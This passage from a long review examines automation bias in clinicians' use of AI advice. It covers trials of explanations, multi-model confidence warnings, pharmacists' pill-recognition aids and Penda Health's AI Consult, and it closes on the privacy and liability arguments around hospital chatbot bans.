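Other experiments give less reason to trust explanations. Bokov and colleagues describe one by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis on the screen, even though the explanations contained errors. They also report that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Written reasoning may help only when the reader has something to check it against, as the radiologists did with the scan. A doctor who asks about an unfamiliar drug may have only the reasoning, and an LLM can write fluent reasoning for a wrong answer too. Spitzer and colleagues add that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that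 produced its answer.

### A traffic light from several models

A warning attached to a particular answer requires less effort from the reader. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team, which had run the planted-error trial in Pakistan, tested this kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI evaluated six vignettes. They could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each, and three of the six contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

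According to the trial's registration, the light's color depends on the average of three ratings of confidence in the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is at or above that figure but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 also wrote the recommendations, so only two of the three ratings come from other models.

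The ratings below are invented, with a test accuracy of 85%. In all three rows the recommendation is wrong.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outside models object | 40 | 60 | 95 | 65 | Red |
| One outside model objects | 70 | 95 | 96 | 87 | Orange |
| All three share the error | 96 | 95 | 97 | 96 | Orange |

Averaging can hide a useful low rating from one model. In the second row, the light would turn red only if Claude rated the recommendation below 64. The doctor sees the same colour whether one model gives a low rating or none does, though the number beside it partly reflects the difference.

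The signal would fail when the models make the same error. Suppose each of two outside models overlooks a wrong recommendation one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it one time in 25, but if they always make the same mistakes, both will overlook it one time in five and the second opinion adds nothing to the first. Developers train these models on much of the same public text, so an outdated guideline or a popular misconception could mislead all of them. The models would also all lack any information the doctor left out when describing the patient, such as a medicine the patient takes.

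This part of the trial was probably an easier test of the method than clinical use would be, because the researchers had put the errors into the recommendations and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. In a clinic it would be rating its own mistakes, and the gap in its knowledge that produced a wrong answer could also make it confident in that answer.

The gain of 7.6 points is an average over all six cases. If the signals had no effect when the advice was sound, the gain was about 15 points per case in the three cases with wrong advice (7.6 × 6 ÷ 3). If a red or orange light also made some doctors lose points by doubting sound advice, the gain with wrong advice was larger. A hospital would want to know whether the signals cause such doubt, because most of the advice its doctors see will be sound.

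The scoring also makes the gain hard to compare with the 14-point loss in the planted-error trial. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, the best final diagnosis earned 18 points and each correct finding earned one. If the other parts were worth about as much as in the American trials, the final diagnosis was worth roughly half the total, compared with two points out of 19 in those trials.

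The doctors saw the test accuracy and the light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The accuracy figure could have misled them, since it came from ordinary test questions, whereas half of the recommendations they saw were wrong.

### Pharmacists and pill recognition

Researchers at the University of Michigan have tested warnings of this kind on pharmacists, using software that recognizes pills. Before a bottle leaves the pharmacy, a pharmacist compares the tablets in it with a reference picture of the prescribed medicine. The Michigan software uses a photograph of the filled bottle to predict which product is inside. It is an image classifier rather than an LLM, so it picks from a fixed set of 352 products and writes no advice.

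To estimate its uncertainty, the program analyses the same photograph 50 times, with different parts of its network randomly switched off each time. The pharmacist sees a small chart that has a green peak if the results agree and is flat and multicoloured if they vary.

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists check 100 bottles with the program and 100 without it. The program showed all the pharmacists whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription, and half of them also saw the uncertainty chart. The program is normally about 98% accurate, but the researchers chose photographs on which it was right only 79% of the time, so that the pharmacists would see enough of its mistakes.

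| Situation | No AI | AI without the chart | AI with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly rejects a wrong medicine | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI rightly approves a correct medicine | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly approves a wrong medicine | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI wrongly rejects a correct medicine | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The percentages show how often the pharmacists decided correctly. The figures without AI are for all wrongly filled or all correctly filled bottles, and they come from a different set of photographs.

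Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protects patients when the AI approves the wrong medicine, which is the most dangerous of the four situations. But each pharmacist faced this situation only twice, and the groups differed by just two bottles, with 25 of 30 caught with the chart and 23 of 30 without it. The evidence is stronger for wrongly rejected medicines, where pharmacists made about 207 correct decisions out of 240 with the chart and 195 without it.

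When the AI rejected a bottle, pharmacists with the chart were better at judging whether the AI was right. When the AI approved one, they were more suspicious of good and bad bottles alike, which explains why their overall score was lower than that of pharmacists without the chart. This suspicion would create extra work at an average American community pharmacy, which dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week. If nearly all of them are correct and the AI approves them, the drop from 99.2% to 94.1% means about 60 more needless rejections a week.

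Each decision took 0.3 to 1.9 seconds less with the chart than without it, but the two groups were different people, and those with the chart were about seven years younger on average. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked eye movements in what appears to be the same experiment and found that the chart made pharmacists look at the original pictures for longer. This finding is hard to reconcile with faster decisions, so the chart's effect on speed is unsettled.

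Tsai and colleagues also found that the pharmacists directed 19% to 26% of their glances at the AI's panels but looked at the photograph of the pills as often as they did without AI. They were still checking the pills themselves, which helps explain why wrong advice hurt their performance relatively little.

### How an error changes trust

Pharmacists lose trust in the program much faster than they gain it. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every bottle they checked with the same kind of program. A correct prediction changed the rating by 3.0 points on average, and an incorrect one changed it by 15.8. The changes became smaller as the pharmacists got used to the program.

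For one block of bottles, the pharmacists in this experiment saw the AI's advice from the start. For another, they decided first and saw the advice only if the AI disagreed. A false alarm about a correct bottle lowered trust by about two points more when it came after the pharmacist's decision. The difference is small, and the counts in the results table suggest that the rows for two types of AI error are swapped, so the pooled figures are safer to rely on.

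The AI disagreed with the pharmacist on about 1,030 of the 4,770 bottles in that block, and it was wrong in about four out of five of these disagreements. It was wrong so often because the researchers had lowered its accuracy to 79%, well below the pharmacists' own. At its normal accuracy, there would be far fewer false alarms. But if any tool alerts users only when it disagrees with them, and they are right more often than it is, most of its alerts will be mistaken and people will learn to dismiss them.

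The percentages and reaction times from Michigan don't carry over to chatbots. The classifier can measure how much its 50 predictions vary across a fixed list of products, while a chatbot generates a figure such as "90% sure" in the same way as the rest of its text. A pharmacist can also usually catch a mistake by carefully comparing the pills with the reference picture beside them, but a doctor reading a chatbot's diagnosis has no equivalent picture to check it against.

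The human reactions are more likely to carry over, with the important exception of losing trust after errors. The screen showed Kim's pharmacists after every bottle whether the AI had been right, so they knew when to trust it less. The junior doctor will probably never hear that his chatbot was wrong about the muscle pain, because the woman may return to a different hospital or see her own GP. His trust can grow with every answer that seems sensible, because he doesn't see the errors that should reduce it.

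### Deciding before seeing the advice

Many people recommend forming an opinion before consulting the AI, because a doctor who has written down a diagnosis can compare the advice with it. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments with conflicting results on whether this helps. In one, by Yin and colleagues, doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the advice after making their own judgement. Veterinary radiologists in the other, by Fogliato and colleagues, did better when they saw the advice first. The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds and rated the AI as less useful.

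In the American trial of AI as a first or second opinion, the results for the final diagnosis and next steps also favoured seeing the AI first. But the trial did not isolate the effect of timing, because the model tended to repeat the second-opinion group's answers.

These results are compatible if deciding before seeing the AI's advice makes people keep their own answers, whether right or wrong. With a strong AI, they would then miss more corrections than they avoid AI mistakes, while with a weak AI the reverse can be true. This might explain why Yin's and Fogliato's experiments conflict, but their tasks and participants also differed, so the reason is unknown.

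Deciding before seeing the advice does not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. All the doctors in the CORA experiment committed to an answer first, and together they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the experts also estimated the share of tumour cells on their own before seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, even though the estimates as a whole became more accurate. Some of these switches would have happened without AI, because a second estimate of the same image rarely matches the first. The 38 wrong switches were about 7% of all 560 estimates, but they would be a higher share of only the cases in which an expert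 could have been misled.

Rosbach and colleagues also compared estimates made with and without time pressure. The rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7%, but under time pressure the experts ended up further from the true value. Because there were only 38 harmful changes, the researchers reported only descriptive figures, without a statistical test. If the pattern holds, time pressure makes the errors from following wrong advice larger but not more frequent.

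### What the remedies gain and what they cost

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first (Everett and colleagues) | 8.9 points worse on final diagnosis and next steps than seeing the AI first; other experiments conflict | The time to work out and record an answer |
| Show uncertainty (Lester and colleagues) | 25 of 30 dangerous approvals caught instead of 23; more needless rejections | Up to 1.9 seconds saved per bottle, then rechecks |
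| Ratings from several models, with a stated accuracy (Qazi and colleagues) | 7.6 points better | A glance, if the software does the rest |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 7.2 points better than a bare diagnosis, partly because the advice was better | About 125 more words to read |
| Training | Not measured | 10 to 20 hours, once |

The two gains of about seven points are not equivalent because Spitzer and colleagues counted correct diagnoses, while Qazi and colleagues used a rubric that also included points for findings and next steps. Only Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice, so their trial is the most direct evidence that a remedy can work against automation bias. But it is a single trial from the team that designed the signal, and the lower end of its interval is 1.4 points.

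There is no figure for the effect of training because neither the planted-error trial nor the traffic-light trial included untrained doctors. Doctors in the traffic-light trial had at least 10 hours of training and still did better with a warning.

Checking citations takes longer than any of these except training and perhaps deciding first. Chanda and colleagues expected 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or one to two minutes each, including the doctor's own answer. That is realistic for one hard diagnosis but much less so for the 55 pairs of medicines on the discharge list, and a tired doctor will drop the slow checks first.

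A warning that appears automatically doesn't depend on the doctor having spare time, but someone has to build it into the software. The junior doctor's personal chatbot has no such warning. He could paste its answer and the full medicine list into another company's chatbot and ask what is wrong with the answer. This would take a minute or two, but none of these experiments tested whether it works.

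## Studies in working clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has let researchers study an LLM during tens of thousands of real appointments. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a one-year internship. The LLM checks the officers' work through AI Consult, a program Penda built into its patient record.

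### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. It works like this:

1. The officer types into the patient's record as usual.
2. When the officer leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o.
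3. A standing prompt tells GPT-4o about the clinic and Kenyan guidelines, and gives examples of minor and serious problems.
4. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
5. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
6. The officer changes the entry or leaves it alone. Any change sets off a new check.

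GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that also powered ChatGPT, but the officer doesn't ask it anything. The software checks every visit, even when the officer feels sure, while a doctor using a chatbot has to suspect a problem before asking about it. If the junior doctor's hospital had such a system, entering clarithromycin would prompt a check against the other medicines in the woman's record. The officer also commits to a decision before seeing any advice on it. However, GPT-4o receives that decision as input, so its advice may still favour the officer's view.

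### Fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues reported 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. They had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI Consult. The physicians scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

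The table gives results from 1 March onwards, except in the last column, which gives results from the first month. The error rates are estimates calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 14% |
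| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) | 4% |

The physicians who rated the visits judged that about half of the patients whose officers had AI Consult still received treatment with a meaningful error. These ratings are uncertain, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only slightly more often than chance (kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have created the improvement.

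A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the record, so they couldn't distinguish an officer who asked about a cough but didn't write down the answer from one who never asked. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the drop in errors, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better records of the same care.

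Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. The models' ratings showed drops in treatment errors of 22% and 19%, larger than the drop in the physicians' ratings, perhaps because officers had edited their notes to pass an LLM's checks. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. Several of its employees are co-authors, alongside Penda staff.

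The software did little by itself in the first month. In both groups, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only officers with AI Consult could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told each of them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching would probably see a smaller benefit.

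Penda's target has a drawback. By the end, the most compliant tenth of officers finished no visits with a red alert still showing. Some red alerts are wrong, so these officers probably followed some bad advice or reworded notes until the alert cleared.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, measured patient outcomes. It was largely independent of OpenAI, which gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

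The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

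Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). This interval is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a slight increase in failures.

The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted figure favours AI. The trial's authors don't explain the reversal, but their table of patients by clinic suggests a reason. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Such imbalances arise easily when researchers randomize officers instead of patients and each clinic has only about six officers. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

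| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 24 of 600 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,600 (2.1%) | 32 of 1,600 (2.0%) |

Patients in the AI group did slightly worse overall, probably because most of them attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Within each clinic, patients probably did better with AI, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. The paper doesn't report failures by clinic, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares patients within each clinic, which removes the distortion.

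The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

### Why better plans may not change outcomes

Expert physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records and rated those from the AI group higher. The AI group's odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Yet the trial found no difference in several decisions that the researchers checked separately, including the correct use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of new cases of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients (only 315 had a fever), so they could have missed a modest improvement. Another possible explanation is that the higher ratings partly reflected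 better-written records.

Improvements in care can be hard to detect in patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A patient with a cold will usually recover whether or not the officer prescribes a needless antibiotic. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, but the trial followed patients for two weeks.

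In the earlier study, AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have made treatment fail within 14 days, AI Consult would prevent roughly 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's designers had planned for a much larger drop, from 2% to 1%, or ten per 1,000. The result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. The designers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

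Patients' behaviour can also hide an improvement in care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently wanted a prescription they didn't need. If an officer rightly refuses one, the patient may go to another clinic, and a study that counts further visits as failures would then count the correct refusal as a failure.

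An earlier version of AI Consult had been available at all 16 clinics during 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used it before the trial. If they also learned something lasting from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The expert physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%), neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The paper's flow chart breaks these responses down by the quality of the advice:

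| Physicians' view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers rejected unsafe advice almost twice as often as safe advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Still, they at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations. The shares of unsafe advice followed and safe advice rejected resemble measures of over-reliance and under-reliance, but the physicians rated the advice, and the chart doesn't show whether the officer's original plan was right.

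The physicians considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified. The officer had refused the advice in 214 of these cases, or about one in five of all decisions. In the others, the officer had followed the advice partly (487 cases) or fully (15 cases).

By these counts, under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. If the officers who rejected the advice had all accepted it, they would have followed 206 more safe recommendations and 17 more unsafe ones. Whether patients would have benefited depends on how serious each mistake was, since one dangerous prescription can do more harm than a dozen omitted blood tests.

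Because the sample includes only red alerts, it also can't show how often the program displayed a green tick beside a mistake and the officer stopped looking. Such errors of omission are an important kind of automation bias. The safety reports from the earlier study contain three cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. These reports can't show whether the officers would have been more careful without the program.

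### Why officers left good advice unused

A clinical officer might reject a valid alert because they are overconfident, tired of alerts, or aware of something about the patient or clinic that the software has no data on. The Penda studies contain some evidence for each explanation.

The best evidence of overconfidence comes from the 2024 version of AI Consult, which worked only when an officer pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed 258,106 visits and gathered the views of 42 staff. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but officers mainly opened the program for difficult or unclear cases. They often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so they may not have sought help when that impression was wrong. Obong’o and colleagues describe a risk of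 "overconfidence-related underutilisation".

Officers gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated in that version, but these ratings don't measure whether they acted on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from the same version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but officers made no changes to their notes in 62%. Some of those notes may have needed no change, since the reviewers had no safety concern about 63% of the original notes.

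Evidence of alert fatigue comes from the later, automatic version. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could set off another, and officers still complained of too many alerts after Penda fixed this. Some officers also wrote up their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so by the time the alert arrived, they would have had to call the patient back to change the plan.

Penda's coaching and technical repairs halved the share of visits left in red within weeks. Considered medical judgement would not have changed so quickly, so much of the earlier inaction probably came from habit, slow software or alerts that officers didn't see. But the tenth of officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had stopped engaging with the program.

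Some refusals were reasonable. One officer complained of still getting red alerts for prescribing injections after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Others wanted the program to suggest medicines that their clinics stocked. In the 2024 records, the LLM labelled an oxygen level of 95% abnormal, although it is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. It also expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition".

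The trial's physicians rarely accepted such reasons. They considered only 18 of the 232 outright refusals justified, so they judged at least 188 of the 206 refusals of safe advice to be mistakes. But physicians who read the record later may not know that a patient couldn't afford a test. Local judgement probably explains more than these 18 refusals, but probably not most of them, given the close match with Kenyan guidelines.

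Officers ignored a lot of good advice but also accepted bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and officers adopted them fully in 25 records and partly in 42, or 58% in total. The rate in the trial was similar, at 60% (25 of 42), although officers asked for the advice in one study and received it automatically in the other. The LLM's advice removed or reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 records, while the risk remained in 548. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

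Under-reliance and over-reliance therefore occurred in the same clinics. Pressing staff to follow more alerts would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, unless they also got better at recognizing bad advice.

### Copying into doctors' notes

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a Chinese trial of PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers looked for a more direct sign of automation bias by checking whether the LLM's text or conclusions turned up in doctors' notes. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with staff help or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those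 who went straight to the specialist.

The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes about patients who had used PreA from notes about those who had not, and it did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call the result "compelling evidence" that clinicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's text.

The trial's design weakens this evidence because it made copying difficult. The researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from copying it into their notes, and doctors spent an average of only 15 seconds on it. A hospital that put the same report in the patient's record, beside an empty box for the doctor's note, might get a different result.

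A doctor can also adopt a wrong diagnosis without copying any text. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Where there were notes to compare, the doctors' diagnoses usually agreed with PreA's, possibly because both were right. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show what these doctors would have done with a wrong suggestion.

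### Learning and loss of skill

Staff who use an LLM every day might learn from it or gradually lose the ability to work without it. The Penda data give some support for learning. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues see this as a sign that officers had begun to avoid common mistakes before the program pointed them out. Officers may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, which is useful if it means recording a temperature they would have left out, but less so if it only means writing a longer note.

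Fewer first alerts can't rule out a loss of skill, because the officers still had the program. Penda could test how well they work without it using little extra software, since AI Consult can run silently and record the alerts it would have shown. If Penda turned off the display for a random half of the experienced users, a first-alert rate that stayed near 35% would suggest lasting learning. A rise above the 45% to 50% rate among officers who had never used the program would suggest that the experienced users had lost skills.

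The paper on the randomized trial warns that long reliance on AI could erode skills. It cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on this risk among doctors who used AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. That study took place in real practice, but it was observational, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same hospitals. It also concerned spotting abnormalities on a screen, a skill that may fade differently from diagnostic reasoning.

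### Free use of a chatbot

The studies described here examined tools adapted to a particular task and place, and none observed clinicians using a general-purpose chatbot however they liked. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* evaluated one such tool on 550 cases in rural Kenyan newborn units. The tool followed national guidelines, and the staff had training and coaching. Independent experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct.

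Of these tools, the 2024 version of AI Consult is the most like ChatGPT on a doctor's phone, because officers decided when to ask it for advice. But it had the patient's record and instructions about Kenyan practice. It also logged every answer, so Agweyu and colleagues could trace harmful advice into the officers' notes. A hospital has no such log when doctors use a chatbot on their own phones.

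## Bans on chatbot use and the alternatives to them

Hospitals can't log what staff ask chatbots on their own phones, and some have responded by banning chatbot use. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the South Metropolitan Health Service in Perth, Australia, learned that staff at its hospitals had used it to write medical notes. The chief executive ordered them to stop because the service had no assurance that patients' information would stay confidential. The order applied to work with patient information or other sensitive data, so a doctor who asked a general question about simvastatin and followed a wrong answer would probably not have broken it.

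More recently, Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a chatbot made for clinicians. It did so after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Its chief information officer then faced objections. The same article cites a *JAMA* study which found that 952,008 American clinicians asked OpenEvidence 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. A hospital that blocks OpenEvidence is therefore probably taking away a tool that many of its staff use. If they switch to ChatGPT on their phones, they will be using a tool with weaker sourcing and no better privacy.

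Health services also issue guidance that stops short of a ban. In June 2025 NHS England warned hospitals and GP practices against AI scribes that did not meet its standards, but its letter did not cover doctors asking chatbots for advice. Many institutions have no written rules. Lupa.cz's *Stát dohání pravidla na používání AI ve zdravotnictví* reports that in a Czech health ministry survey, 39% of institutions had no internal rules on AI and nearly 30% had only informal ones. Fewer than a third had formal rules, although two thirds had used or tested AI.

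### What privacy law and the makers' terms forbid

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American law on medical privacy, doesn't ban chatbots. It lets a hospital share patient information with a company that works for it if the hospital first obtains "satisfactory assurance" that the company will protect the information. In practice, the two sign a contract called a business associate agreement. A doctor's personal ChatGPT account normally has no such contract, so pasting a discharge letter into it is likely to break the rule, even if the answer is accurate and nobody else reads the letter.

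The rule doesn't cover information that no longer identifies the patient. One way to meet that standard is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, exact dates and ages over 89. The junior doctor in the opening case could ask about "a 78-year-old woman" with aching thighs and list her eleven medicines, but he couldn't paste in her discharge letter, because it has her name and admission date.

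In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a stricter default, because Article 9 prohibits processing "data concerning health" unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical diagnosis and care by people bound to professional secrecy. A hospital that uses an outside company to handle the data also needs a contract that controls what the company does with them. Removing the patient's name may not exempt the data from the GDPR, because they are still personal if someone could reasonably work out whose they are.

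*Korištenje besplatnih AI alata kod obrade osobnih podataka je kršenje GDPR-a*, from the Croatian news digest Monitor.hr, claims that using any free or privately paid AI account for clients' data breaches the GDPR, because the companies train their models on the questions and process them outside the EU without consent. That is too broad, since some accounts let users turn training off and the GDPR allows transfers abroad under certain safeguards. But when a doctor uses a personal account, there is no contract between the hospital and the AI company, and the doctor can't easily fix that.

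An investigative judge in Rotterdam, the Netherlands, held that a person who typed confidential text into ChatGPT, to draft a message apparently meant for a lawyer, had shared it with a third party and lost legal privilege. The law firm Loyens & Loeff objects in *Legal Professional Privilege And AI* (2026) that using an AI tool doesn't automatically disclose information to a third party, and that the ruling ignores differences between products' data terms. The case concerned a lawyer's client, so it doesn't settle what counts as a breach of medical confidentiality.

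The chatbot makers' terms restrict less than they appear to. The usage policies that OpenAI published in October 2025 forbid tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A doctor who reads the answer and makes the decision meets that condition, so the rule mainly restricts people who use ChatGPT in place of a doctor. OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT for Clinicians for individual American clinicians, and offers to sign the agreements that HIPAA requires. An independent doctor could sign one for her own patients, but an employed doctor usually can't sign for the hospital, which has its own duty to protect patient records.

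### The case for a ban

The best argument for a ban is that some of the harm from chatbot use can't be undone. A hospital can't retrieve a patient's record from another company's servers, though it can lift a ban later. Insurance Journal (2025) describes doctors and nurses across Canada using public chatbots to write notes, translate discharge summaries and summarize patient data, which takes sensitive information out of the hospital's control, but it also reports that Canadian figures are scarce. The risk grows with use because each question may expose another patient's data.

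The second argument is that nobody has tested a general-purpose chatbot for the specific job it would do. The Italian data protection authority warned the public in July 2025 that AI tools that are not medical devices do not go through regulators' safety checks, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Garante Adopts Statement on Health Data and AI*. A hospital would not let a doctor bring in an untested heart monitor from home, although the comparison is imperfect because doctors also consult colleagues, textbooks and Google without a regulator's approval. Still, a chatbot's answer looks much more like a finished decision about the patient than a page of search results does.

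A hospital that bans chatbots cannot audit the advice doctors get from them on their own phones, because it has no record of those conversations. If a model starts giving a wrong dose after an update, the hospital has no list of the patients whose doctors asked about that drug.

Legal responsibility is also unclear. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), which draws on replies from 50 of the region's 53 countries, warns that AI is spreading in health care without basic legal safety nets for patients and health workers. The doctor is the most obvious person to blame, because courts generally ask whether a competent colleague would have acted the same way, and having followed a chatbot's advice is a weak defence. The hospital may be liable as the employer. In many legal systems, this can be true even if the employee broke a workplace rule, so a ban protects the hospital less than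 it might expect.

The patient could also try to sue the chatbot's maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But she would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is harder when a doctor read the chatbot's answer and independently decided what to prescribe. KG Legal's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* (2026) concludes that it is still difficult to establish who is legally responsible when medical AI goes wrong.

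Automation bias strengthens all four arguments. The usual alternative to a ban is to rely on doctors' judgement, but planted errors lowered the scores of even the trained doctors in Pakistan. A ban that people obeyed would protect patients without relying on doctors to notice a chatbot's mistakes.

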